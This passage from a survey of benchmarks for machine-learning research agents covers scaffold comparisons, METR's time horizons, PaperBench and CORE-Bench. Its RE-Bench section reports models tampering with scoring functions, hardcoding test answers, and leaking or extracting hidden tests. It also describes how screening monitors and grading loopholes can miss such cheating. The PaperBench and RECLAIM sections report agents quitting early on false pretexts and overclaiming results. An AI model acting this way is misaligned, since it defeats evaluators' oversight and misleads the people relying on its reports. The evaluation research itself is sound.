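A simplified search rule may miss features that make a complete system work, so the researchers also ran four published scaffolds on the same hardware, with the same models and 24-hour budget. MLEvolve builds a tree of scripts, and the model writes each one in a single reply. *MLEvolve* (2026) lists settings that its developers fixed in advance for all 75 competitions, including a limit of 500 search steps and three parallel branches. AiScientist keeps its notes in files and lets the model decide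 what to do next. In Arbor, a coordinating agent maintains a tree of ideas and sends them to other agents to test. ScienceFlow can run several exploring agents at once.

For this comparison, the researchers repaired four competitions with missing data or leaked answers. The table gives the self-selected medal rates on all 30.

| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
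| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | not reported |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | not reported | 20.0% | 22.2% | not reported |

No published scaffold significantly beat Malena with any of the three larger models. Arbor's lead with DeepSeek V4 Flash could have been due to chance. But with Gemma, the smallest model, MLEvolve finished 10.5 percentile points ahead of Malena (6.4 to 14.7), though the difference in medals was not significant. A weaker model may benefit from a program that determines its next step.

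In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that the same small model could perform very differently in different scaffolds. They trained models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on artificial machine-learning tasks, and the improvement carried over to scaffolds the models had not encountered in training. This fits the idea that training can replace some of the guidance people otherwise write into the scaffold.

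The choice of scaffold can still matter, since GLM 5.2's medal rate ranged from 24.4% to 62.5% depending on which one it used. Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that elaborate scaffolds bring little benefit with strong models, but their results also show that a badly matched scaffold can greatly lower the medal rate.

Some of that gap may come from how Malena's developers ran the other systems. They acknowledge that they may have tuned their own agent more carefully. ScienceFlow's results are the clearest reason for concern. Its reported medal rate on all 75 competitions was 70.2% with a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, but on these 30 it was 34.4% with the final version. The harder selection can't easily explain the difference, because if ScienceFlow had performed at the lower rate on these 30, it would have needed medals in about 42 of the other 45 to average 70.2%. The repaired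 competitions, the hardware and the configuration may all have contributed.

The researchers tried to treat the other systems fairly. They fixed bugs that stopped two of them from working with GLM 5.2, and tested whether different settings would help. On ten competitions with DeepSeek V4 Flash, MLEvolve won no medals when the model reasoned at maximum length. At medium length it won medals in 25% of attempts, because shorter replies let it complete more than three times as many search steps. The researchers used the medium setting for that model but kept the maximum for the others.

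A second benchmark, NatureBench, gave a similar result. Agents try to beat published results from journals in the Nature family and can check their scores during the run, which leaves less room for error in choosing the answer. On 40 tasks with GLM 5.2, Malena beat the published result in 21.7% of cases, AiScientist in 17.5% and MLEvolve in 10.8%. With Kimi K3, Malena and AiScientist were nearly equal, at 26.7% and 27.1%.

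### What the model does without a search rule

Brilliantov and colleagues examined Malena's code at successive points in the runs to find out how the agent manages without a search rule. Malena usually builds one complete solution early and then improves it piece by piece. In a competition to identify individual whales from photographs of their tails, it settled on a two-stage method within the first 17 of 80 saved versions, first turning each photograph into a list of numbers and then looking for the most similar known whale. The other 63 versions kept that structure and changed parts of it, such as the image model or the threshold for declaring a whale new. The agent keeps its data-handling code and trained models, so it doesn't have to rebuild them for every idea.

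The researchers also had GLM 5.2 label the techniques in each version of the code on ten competitions. Late in a run, Malena concentrated more on final improvements such as combining several models, while MLEvolve's mix of techniques hardly changed after the first tenth of the run. Malena also used relatively rare techniques, so its steady refinement did not limit it to standard approaches. These observations suggest how the model could plausibly guide the search in place of a search rule, but they don't establish that this behaviour caused the higher scores.

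### Why search design seemed to matter in 2025

A year earlier, Toledo and colleagues had found that search design could raise an agent's score. They divided a scaffold like AIDE into a search policy, which picks the script to work on, and operators, the prompts that make the model draft, debug or improve it. Besides AIDE's greedy policy, they tried evolutionary search, which can combine two scripts, and Monte Carlo tree search, which uses a balancing rule similar to UCB1.

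With AIDE's original operators, the more sophisticated policies brought no clear benefit. Toledo and colleagues then rewrote the operators to prompt the model for simple solutions first and more complex ones later. They also showed it a narrower set of earlier attempts to get more varied ideas, and gave it the history of repairs when debugging so that it wouldn't undo them. The best combination of policy and operators raised the medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7% on the 22 low-complexity competitions.

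The main change since then is that the model can do more within one step. Toledo and colleagues mostly used DeepSeek R1, which wrote a whole script at once and could not investigate an error before replying. The scaffold had to choose which earlier attempts the model should see and when it should debug. In the experiments by Brilliantov and colleagues, the model does these things itself within a single step, so the search rule's choice of solution matters less. Results from 2025 already suggested that the environment mattered as much as the search. Toledo and colleagues gained 10.7 points over AIDE's published results just by running AIDE in their own software environment, on newer hardware. A later version of that environment raised their best result to 55%.

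Hambardzumyan and colleagues also replaced the fixed prompts with agents that can run commands and debug interactively, but they kept an evolutionary search and spread it over eight graphics cards. Their agent reached an average percentile of 81.5 in 24 hours on a nearly identical set of 30 competitions, and they report that each part of the design contributed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for Malena, which had a single card. A scaffold with eight cards has to divide the work among them, and doing that well could help more than it does on one machine.

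How well a search rule works may also depend on the task. *FML-bench* (2026) compares six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, using the same software to run their experiments. A simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree-search agent, and both were well ahead of the other four. Greedy search tended to work better when many possible changes would improve the result, and broader search when few would. The researchers then built an agent that switches to broader exploration when progress stalls, and it outperformed all six.

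## RE-Bench and METR's timed tasks: agents against human experts

RE-Bench times human experts on the same tasks as the agents, whereas MLE-bench takes its human scores from old Kaggle leaderboards. RE-Bench comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks.

RE-Bench has seven tasks in machine-learning research engineering. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) rates each at eight hours of human work. Software scores the results on a continuous scale, so a solution can always be a little better. In one task, Optimize a Kernel, the agent must write a faster version of an operation that runs on a graphics card. In another, it must shorten the run time of a script that fine-tunes a model while still producing nearly the same model weights.

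Kwa and colleagues convert these scores into passes and failures by counting an agent as passing if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Roughly half of those experts would fail by the same rule, unless a few extreme scores distort the average.

The experts are skilled but new to the tasks. Across METR's wider set of timed tasks, they have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. To test how much familiarity with a project matters, Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with maintainers on a small set of changes to METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer, and the agents' results fitted their times better than the maintainers'. An operator supervising an agent on their own project would therefore know much more about the work than the experts in RE-Bench's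 human baseline knew about theirs.

### Why the time budget decides who leads

Agents usually start faster than people. METR's web page of its latest measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write code in one go and need to look up less. People spend their first hours understanding the problem, but they use the later hours better than agents do. *PaperBench* (2025) found that OpenAI's model o1 led at first and human researchers overtook it after 24 hours, a pattern the paper calls consistent with RE-Bench.

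The time budget can therefore determine whether the agent or the expert scores higher. Suppose an agent scores 40 points after one hour and 50 after eight, while an expert scores 5 and then 70. The agent leads by 35 points after one hour but trails by 20 after eight.

Kwa and colleagues examined failed runs on the wider set of tasks, and their findings suggest one reason why agents gained less from extra time. A GPT-4 model from November 2023 kept repeating failed actions in 12 of 31 unsuccessful runs. The later o1 did so in only 2 of 32, but it gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. These counts don't show that o1 was more inclined to give up, because it solved more of the tasks and so its failures were on harder ones. Early stopping is still among the easiest failures for an operator to prevent, because noticing that an agent has hours left takes no expertise.

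### A score the agent can see

On a task like Optimize a Kernel, the agent can measure the running time it is scored on. It changes the code, times it and keeps the change if the code runs faster. This makes it much less likely to submit the wrong version than an agent that relies on a validation score, so the selection gap should be small. The visible score thus lets the agent do part of two of the operator's jobs, checking results and picking the final answer.

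This probably makes unattended agents look better than they would in ordinary research. Kwa and colleagues found that agents struggled more when a task gave no clear feedback or when they had to look for relevant information. METR also reports that agents perform substantially worse when their work is graded as a whole rather than by an algorithm.

An agent that can see the scoring function can also try to tamper with it. OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3 and o4-mini summarises METR's tests of early versions of both models. In 5 of 24 runs of Optimize a Kernel, METR caught o3 successfully tampering with the scoring function. One method was to replace the calls to the timing functions so that they recorded a minimal run time. The resulting scores were implausibly high, so an operator who looked at them would probably have become suspicious.

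Across all of METR's tasks, o3 attempted to game the scoring in only about 1% of runs, so the problem was concentrated in certain tasks. The fine-tuning script was another such task. A post on the blog of BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, describes a rerun of it, chosen because METR had reported very high rates of gaming there.

METR also found low overall rates of cheating when it tested other models in June 2025. It ran six DeepSeek and Qwen models eight times each on 131 tasks from RE-Bench and HCAST, its larger collection of software tasks. In each model's 1,048 runs, METR counted between 2 and 15 cheating attempts, or 0.2% to 1.4%. Most often, the agent wrote the expected test answers directly into its program or changed the testing code, although the instructions forbade that. None of these attempts earned a perfect score.

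The true rates may be higher. METR used a language model to screen the transcripts, and people inspected only the runs it rated at least 8 out of 10 for cheating. METR instructed the model to give a lower rating when it was unsure, which reduces false alarms but misses more borderline cases.

Such rates are also weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, argues that METR's figures depend on the task and scaffold and can't isolate the effect of a model's size or training. In a tool-use benchmark that the survey cites, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. In METR's runs, however, DeepSeek-V3 made ten cheating attempts and R1, a close relative of R1-Zero, made two. Either comparison alone could mislead a reader about how reinforcement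 learning affects a model's honesty.

The measured rate of gaming also depends on how gaming is defined. *SpecBench* (2026) counts any case in which the measured score improves but real performance does not, whether or not the agent touched the scoring code. By that standard, 73.8% of evaluations on Kernel-Bench involved gaming. The gap between measured and real performance widened as agents got more steps. If RE-Bench's speed tasks behave similarly, longer unattended runs could produce higher but less trustworthy scores.

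Some apparent cheating comes from a badly made task. In *EvilGenie* (2025), agents gamed programming problems much more often when the problem was ambiguous or its tests contradicted its description. Some of these problems had tests that were very hard to pass honestly. Experiments with planted shortcuts, such as *BAITBENCH* (2026), avoid this difficulty because the researchers know in advance which route is illegitimate.

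### From pass marks to a time horizon

METR combines results from RE-Bench, HCAST and a set of shorter tasks into a single measure, the 50% time horizon. An agent's horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. It doesn't measure how long the agent can work alone, since an agent with a two-hour horizon might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes an expert two hours.

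To estimate the horizon, METR first determines how long each task takes people. For most tasks, it pays experts to attempt them and uses the geometric mean of the successful times. In the original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, so the experts had trouble with them as well. METR then runs the agent several times on every task, marks each run as a success or a failure, and fits a curve:

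$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function *σ* turns any number into a probability, and it turns zero into one half. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, so the agent succeeds half the time.

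Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes for o3. They also found that the 80% horizon, the length of task that an agent completes four times out of five, is usually about a fifth of the 50% horizon. With natural logarithms, that ratio corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. For a model with o3's 50% horizon and this *β*, the formula predicts success in 89% of runs on a ten-minute task and 22% on an eight-hour task, the length assigned to RE-Bench's tasks.

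Individual tasks don't follow the curve closely. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who knew which tasks were in each group could focus mostly on those where the agent needs help, but the horizon alone doesn't identify them.

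RE-Bench now contributes only a small part of the measurement. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and all 73 additions came from HCAST. METR still lists RE-Bench as a source, but RE-Bench's seven tasks can make up at most about 3% of the suite. METR also revised or removed dozens of other tasks, generally because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was faulty, or they were easy to game.

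The suite is weakest on the long tasks needed to measure the best current models. It has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them and uses estimates for the rest. In a progress report the following month, METR (2026) called the suite nearly saturated, meaning that too few of its tasks were still difficult for the best models. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its web page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

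### Three horizons from the same runs

In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours. The same runs give an estimate of 71 hours if METR discards the cheating ones, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

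An invented example, with numbers chosen to resemble METR's, shows why the estimate changes so much. Suppose an agent succeeds without cheating in 95% of its runs on one-hour tasks. In 100 runs on ten-hour tasks, it succeeds 50 times without cheating, gets a passing score by cheating 35 times and fails 15 times. In METR's formula, the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. At one hour, the log-odds are 2.94. If the cheating runs count as failures, the success rate at ten hours is 50% and the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is ten hours.

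If the cheating runs count as successes, the success rate at ten hours is 85% and the log-odds are 1.73. The log-odds fell by only 1.21 as the task length grew tenfold. At that pace, the length must grow by another factor of 10^(1.73/1.21), or about 27, before the log-odds reach zero. This puts the horizon at about 270 hours, although no task in the example takes longer than ten.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success at ten hours (invented) | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval) |
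|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50 of 100 | 10 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discard | 50 of 65 | 49 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | 85 of 100 | 270 hours | over 270 hours |

The real suite has many more task lengths, but it also has few long tasks to constrain the far end of the curve. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so that interval extends to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what the model can do.

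The choice also changes how the model ranks. The news outlet Transformer pointed out in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring how often an unattended agent succeeds without cheating. But it can underestimate what the model can do, because a model that finds a loophole may never try the intended solution. An operator who caught the exploit and told the model to solve the task properly would presumably turn some of those failures into successes. Leaving GPT-5.6 Sol unsupervised could therefore lower its success rate a lot, but these runs can't measure by how much. Better initial instructions might prevent part of this loss, since METR believes that prompts and the exact wording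 of tasks also affect how often models cheat.

As with MLE-bench, people still check the runs afterwards. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide which to rescore. A full evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and often needs restarts because the test infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. METR says a full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

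METR instead judged GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

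## PaperBench: rebuilding a published paper from scratch

In PaperBench, the agent gets a machine-learning paper and has to write the code, run the experiments and reproduce the paper's results. Unlike in RE-Bench's speed tasks, it has no score to check its work against, and it can't see the grading criteria. It has to judge for itself which parts matter most, whether its results are right and when to stop, and in 2025 most of the agents stopped far too soon.

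OpenAI built PaperBench from 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning had selected for special presentation. The papers cover 12 topics, including reinforcement learning and probabilistic methods. OpenAI estimates that a human expert would need at least several days to replicate any one of them.

### The rerun on a fresh machine

The agent may browse the web, but it may not look at the original authors' code or anyone else's replication. In OpenAI's main experiments, it had one A10 graphics card and up to 12 hours. It must deliver a folder of code containing a script, reproduce.sh, that runs every experiment from start to finish.

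When the attempt ends, the grading software copies the folder to a fresh machine and runs the script there. Only files that the script creates or changes during this rerun count as evidence of a result. If the agent typed the paper's accuracy figures into a results file, that file gets no credit because it is older than the rerun.

A script could still write the copied figures into a new file while it runs. The judge might miss this because, when grading results, it sees reproduce.sh and the output files but not the rest of the source code. The developers acknowledge that they can't rule out loopholes in the grading.

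PaperBench allowed the rerun up to 12 hours, but the agents' scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average. Most scripts presumably crashed or ran only a small part of the paper's experiments.

### How the rubric turns partial work into a score

Each paper has its own rubric, which two engineers drafted and one of the paper's authors checked over several weeks. The rubric is a tree. The root states that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions, and each branch divides this into smaller requirements until a person could check one in under 15 minutes. These smallest requirements are the leaves, and the 20 rubrics have 8,316 of them. The leaves are of three types:

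- Code development (3,674 leaves): the source code appears to implement something correctly.
- Execution (4,076 leaves): the rerun carried out a particular step.
- Result match (566 leaves): the output agrees with a particular finding in the paper.

The judge passes or fails each leaf. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the items directly below it, and the weights reflect importance rather than difficulty. Suppose a paper proposes a new training method and shows that it beats an older one. An invented rubric might look like this:

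| Branch (weight) | Leaf (weight) | Type | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method (1) | The code computes the new loss function (1) | Code development | Pass |
| New method (1) | The code trains a model with it (1) | Code development | Pass |
| Comparison (2) | The code compares the two methods (1) | Code development | Pass |
| Comparison (2) | The script runs the comparison and saves the accuracies (1) | Execution | Fail |
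| Comparison (2) | The new method is more accurate (2) | Result match | Fail |

The first branch scores 100%. The second scores 1 out of 4, or 25%. The comparison counts twice as much, so the replication score is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25)/3 = 50%. This agent never ran the comparison and reproduced none of the paper's findings, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that an agent reproduced half the results. The developers give partial credit deliberately, so that the benchmark can show gradual improvement.

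### How accurate is the judge?

Grading one submission by hand took experts tens of hours in early trials, so OpenAI uses a language model, o3-mini, as the judge. To test it, the developers graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared its grades with their own. They report an F1 score of 0.83, where random grading scored 0.49. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the judge's passes that are correct with the share of deserved passes that it gives. The judge's accuracy was also 0.83, so it disagreed with the human graders on about one leaf in six.

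Those errors can't fall at random. If they did, the judge would wrongly pass a sixth of failed leaves, and bad submissions would look better and good ones worse. An agent that deserved 20% would score about 30%, and one that deserved 70% would score about 63%. Even an empty submission would score about 17%, but several agents averaged under 5%. The judge probably makes most of its mistakes on code that looks plausible.

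The scores by type of leaf support this. The judge's F1 was 0.94 for result matches and 0.82 for execution, but only 0.72 for code development, where agents earn nearly all their credit. Comparisons between agents are more reliable than the absolute scores, because the same judge grades all the agents. They could still be misleading if one agent writes code that looks better than it works.

### Stopping early, and what happened without the option

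OpenAI first tested six models with BasicAgent, a simple scaffold that lets the model use a command line, a Python tool, a web browser and a file reader until it ends the task or runs out of time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 21.0%, followed by o1 at 13.2%. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini all scored 6% or less.

The developers read several logs and found that every model except Claude often stopped early, reporting either that it had finished or that it had hit a problem it couldn't solve. Some agents on MLE-bench did the same. The developers had already renamed the "submit" tool "end task" and told the model to keep working until time ran out, but these changes made little difference. The models usually justified stopping by claiming they had been asked for only a partial reproduction. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they told the agent not to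 worry if it failed to reproduce some parts and promised partial credit.

The developers then built IterativeAgent, which has no tool for ending the task, so the model has to work for the full 12 hours. They tried it with three of the models.

| Model | Scaffold | Replication score | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | BasicAgent | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
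| o1 | IterativeAgent | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | BasicAgent | 2.6% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| o3-mini | IterativeAgent | 8.5% | 16.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | BasicAgent | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | IterativeAgent | 16.1% | 27.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

IterativeAgent almost doubled o1's score, but the gain may not have come entirely from preventing early stopping, because IterativeAgent also changed the prompts. They asked the model to take only the next step each time and to prioritise the most important parts of the paper. The developers had noticed that o1 tended to attempt the whole task in a single reply, so this advice might have helped it even if it could still stop early.

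Claude's result suggests that the prompts mattered. Claude rarely stopped early with BasicAgent, so removing the option to stop would have helped it little, and something else must explain its drop of almost five points. The developers conclude that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. They suspect that Claude would have beaten o1's 24.4% if they had kept the old prompts and only prevented it from stopping. Running each model with both sets of prompts, with and without the option to stop, would have separated the two effects, but they tried only two of the four combinations.

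The last three columns also show that, with the extra time, o1's code-development score more than doubled, but its execution score didn't rise and it still matched no results. Tripling the time to 36 hours raised its replication score only to 26.0%. An operator who merely told o1 to keep working would probably have got more code out of it, which a scaffold can do automatically, but getting the code to run and reproduce the paper's results would have taken a different kind of help.

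### The human baseline

OpenAI recruited eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were working towards one, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. Participants worked part-time over four weeks on the papers they felt most confident about. After the first week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. Participants could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, but could not use the websites forbidden to the agents. The recorded hours include time when their experiments ran unattended.

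One attempt ended at 24 hours, which left three papers for the full comparison. The best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, and o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers in its 36-hour run. o1's early lead over the human researchers, mentioned in the section on RE-Bench, didn't last because its score hardly rose after the first hour.

Taking the best of three attempts favours the human experts, because o1's figure appears to be an average over repeated runs. In the published results for o1's 12-hour runs, counting only its best run on each of the 20 papers raises its average from 24.4% to 29.8%. A similar increase would close about a third of the 15-point gap between o1 and the experts.

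The human attempts were also far from complete replications. They earned 72.4% of the credit for code development, but only 20.4% for execution and 8.9% for matching results. People did much better than o1 at getting experiments to run, which accounts for part of the gap between them.

Participants could use AI assistants, so the human baseline measures people working with AI. Comparing it with o1's score doesn't show how much human help would improve o1's results, because the researchers didn't keep the model, scaffold or time the same.

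### What people prepare before the run

Agents on PaperBench work without help during the run, but people removed many obstacles in advance. The developers excluded papers that lack the detail needed for replication, need several linked machines, or depend on closed models that have no workable substitute. They also wrote an addendum to each paper, with clarifications from its authors and a list of parts the agent can ignore. A researcher replicating a paper would normally have to work these details out or email the authors.

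Developers who test an agent are also supposed to give it credentials for online services. OpenAI gave its agents access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, and an account with $1,000 of credit for using OpenAI's models. Without these, an agent might have got stuck at a login page that an operator could have dealt with in minutes.

People also compile a blacklist of websites for each paper. OpenAI's monitor searches the agents' logs for these addresses, and a person reviews each match. The reviewers found that 10 of 646 runs had used a forbidden source, and they set those scores to zero. Six of these runs were by Gemini 2.0 Flash (about one in ten of its runs), three by DeepSeek-R1 and one by GPT-4o. The monitor can't detect when an agent uses a copy of the code from an unlisted address or remembers the code from training.

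### Code-Dev, a cheaper version that never runs the code

A 12-hour run with o1 cost about $400 per paper, plus $66 for grading. OpenAI therefore released a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the rerun and grades only the code-development leaves. Agents don't need a graphics card, and grading costs about $10 per paper.

o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so success at writing the code is a weak guide to the full score. Code-Dev also relies entirely on the type of leaf that the judge grades least accurately.

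Code-Dev has made it easier to test how much preparation helps. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) compares three scaffolds on five of the papers, counting the best of three attempts. With o3-mini, BasicAgent scored 17.9%, IterativeAgent 24.6% and PaperCoder, a scaffold designed for turning papers into code, 42.3%. The researchers then gave the agents a library of techniques and tested code that software had compiled from related papers, leaving out the blacklisted code. The library raised PaperCoder's score to 53.2%.

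The benefit varied widely between papers. With BasicAgent and o3-mini, the library added 24 points on one paper and nothing on another. A scaffold and library built in advance can replace some of the guidance an operator would give about writing code. Code-Dev doesn't measure whether they also help an agent get its experiments working.

### Scores in 2026

Newer models do better on the full benchmark, though their scores remain low. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on all 20 papers. It introduced AiScientist, one of the scaffolds that Brilliantov and colleagues later ran on Kaggle competitions. In AiScientist, a coordinating agent assigns reading, planning, coding and experiments to specialist agents, which record their findings in shared files.

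| Scaffold | Model | Replication score | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| BasicAgent | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.3% | $6.25 |
| IterativeAgent | Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | $27.44 |
| AiScientist | Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5% | $15.67 |
| BasicAgent | GLM-5 | 22.6% | $4.90 |
| IterativeAgent | GLM-5 | 22.4% | $54.90 |
| AiScientist | GLM-5 | 33.7% | $12.20 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 29.5% | $33.05 |

These agents had 24 hours and a newer graphics card, and GPT-5.4 graded their work, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025. They also can't be compared with the human score of 41.4%, which covers only three papers.

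IterativeAgent had almost doubled o1's score, but it made practically no difference to these two models' average scores and cost several times as much as BasicAgent. Scores on individual papers changed much more, in both directions. With Gemini, switching from BasicAgent to IterativeAgent raised the score on one paper from 21% to 45% and lowered it on another from 25% to 3%. With that much variation, a modest overall benefit or loss could easily go undetected. Still, the large gain of 2025 didn't recur, which suggests that forcing an agent to keep working no longer helps much.

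AiScientist scored about ten points higher than the simpler scaffolds with the same models. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared files, its score with GLM-5 fell by 6.4 points. Keeping a record of earlier decisions and failures therefore seems to matter in work this long, and an operator would also provide one. But BasicAgent, as OpenAI built it, deletes old messages when the model's context fills up, so it is a weak baseline for testing memory. The comparison with Codex involves a different model as well as a different scaffold.

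*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, asked four agents to reproduce one chosen result from each of 100 papers published in 2025, and found that agents still leave most of their computing budget unused. For 33 of the papers, the original authors had released no code, so the agent had to write it, as on PaperBench. The best agent reproduced the result for 5 of these, or 15%. Unfinished work earns no credit towards this figure, which makes it much stricter than a replication score.

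Across all 100 papers, failed attempts used an average of 29% of their GPU-hour budget, so more computing time might not have helped. The most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's reported results. In successful runs that had to rebuild a method, the agents checked the rebuilt part against a reported value before starting compute-heavy experiments.

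The agents also misjudged their own success. They claimed to have reproduced 128 results, but the benchmark's automatic auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and got credit for 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and got credit for 27. An operator relying on the final reports would have accepted many failures and rejected some successes. Stronger agents may assess their work better, but Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost.

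### PaperBenchX: reproduction outside machine learning

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a related benchmark, provides evidence on the strongest current models. It has 93 tasks from fields outside machine learning, such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry, biology and robotics. In each task, the agent must reproduce a key experiment from one paper, using simulators and other software from that field. Time limits range from 4 to 72 hours, with a median of 7.

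As on PaperBench, the grading software reruns reproduce.sh in a clean environment and counts only the files that the rerun produces. It also cuts off internet access during the rerun. A model then applies a hidden rubric that covers setting up the scientific model, running it, and validating the paper's claim. A task counts as fully reproduced if it scores above 90%.

| Model | Average score | Fully reproduced | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
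|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 13 of 93 | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12 of 93 | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9 of 93 | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7 of 93 | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.2% | 7 of 93 | 62.4% | 60.7% | 42.3% |
| HY3 | 27.5% | 2 of 93 | 36.8% | 40.6% | 19.7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 refused 11 of the tasks, so its score uses Opus 5's results for those. GPT-5.6 Sol graded every submission, including its own, though automatic checks covered requirements such as file formats and numerical tolerances.

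Wu and colleagues tested ten agents on 93 tasks, 71 of which no agent fully reproduced. Unlike the agents of 2025, the best ones usually got their experiments to run, and they lost most of their marks in validation. Even when an agent scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, it fully reproduced the task only 17% of the time.

These scores also depend on preparation by experts with doctoral-level training, who spent more than 1,000 hours building and checking the tasks. They chose the claim, installed the software, and specified the conditions to test and the evidence to deliver. An agent that had to do this itself would probably score lower.

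Longer runs didn't reliably produce better work. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took an average of 373 turns per task and scored 45.5%, while Fable 5.1 took 113 and scored 58.2%. Some agents stopped too early and left nothing to grade, and others spent hours on a simulation that was wrong from the start.

One task involved simulating 39 versions of a device that couples light into an optical chip. Kimi K3 set up the scientific model better than any other agent, but one set of its simulations returned "not a number" instead of a value. Wu and colleagues recommend checking a single case before starting the full series. An operator checking the first output would have seen the problem.

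## CORE-Bench: rerunning a paper's own code

In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published study and must report what the code produces when it runs. This is much easier than rebuilding the experiments from the paper alone, as PaperBench requires, yet the best agent of 2024 succeeded on only about one paper in five. In December 2025 the benchmark's developers declared it solved. Better models account for part of the rise, but the final score also depended on a different scaffold and manual corrections to the grading.

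### From a published study to a test

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses 90 papers from CodeOcean, a site where researchers publish their code together with a software environment that runs it. The papers include 37 in computer science, 28 in social science and 25 in medicine. Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty, which makes 270 tasks. Half of the papers are for developing agents and half are for testing them.

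In each task, the agent must answer one to eight questions about the code's output. It might have to report a neural network's test accuracy after the tenth round of training, or the correlation between two sensor readings in a particular plot. The agent solves the task only if it gets every answer right, and each task has at least one question whose answer it can't realistically guess, such as an open-ended numerical answer.

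Some code gives slightly different results each time, so the researchers ran every paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should land 19 times out of 20. The usual formula for three runs with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$ is

$$\bar{x}\pm 4.30\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}}$$

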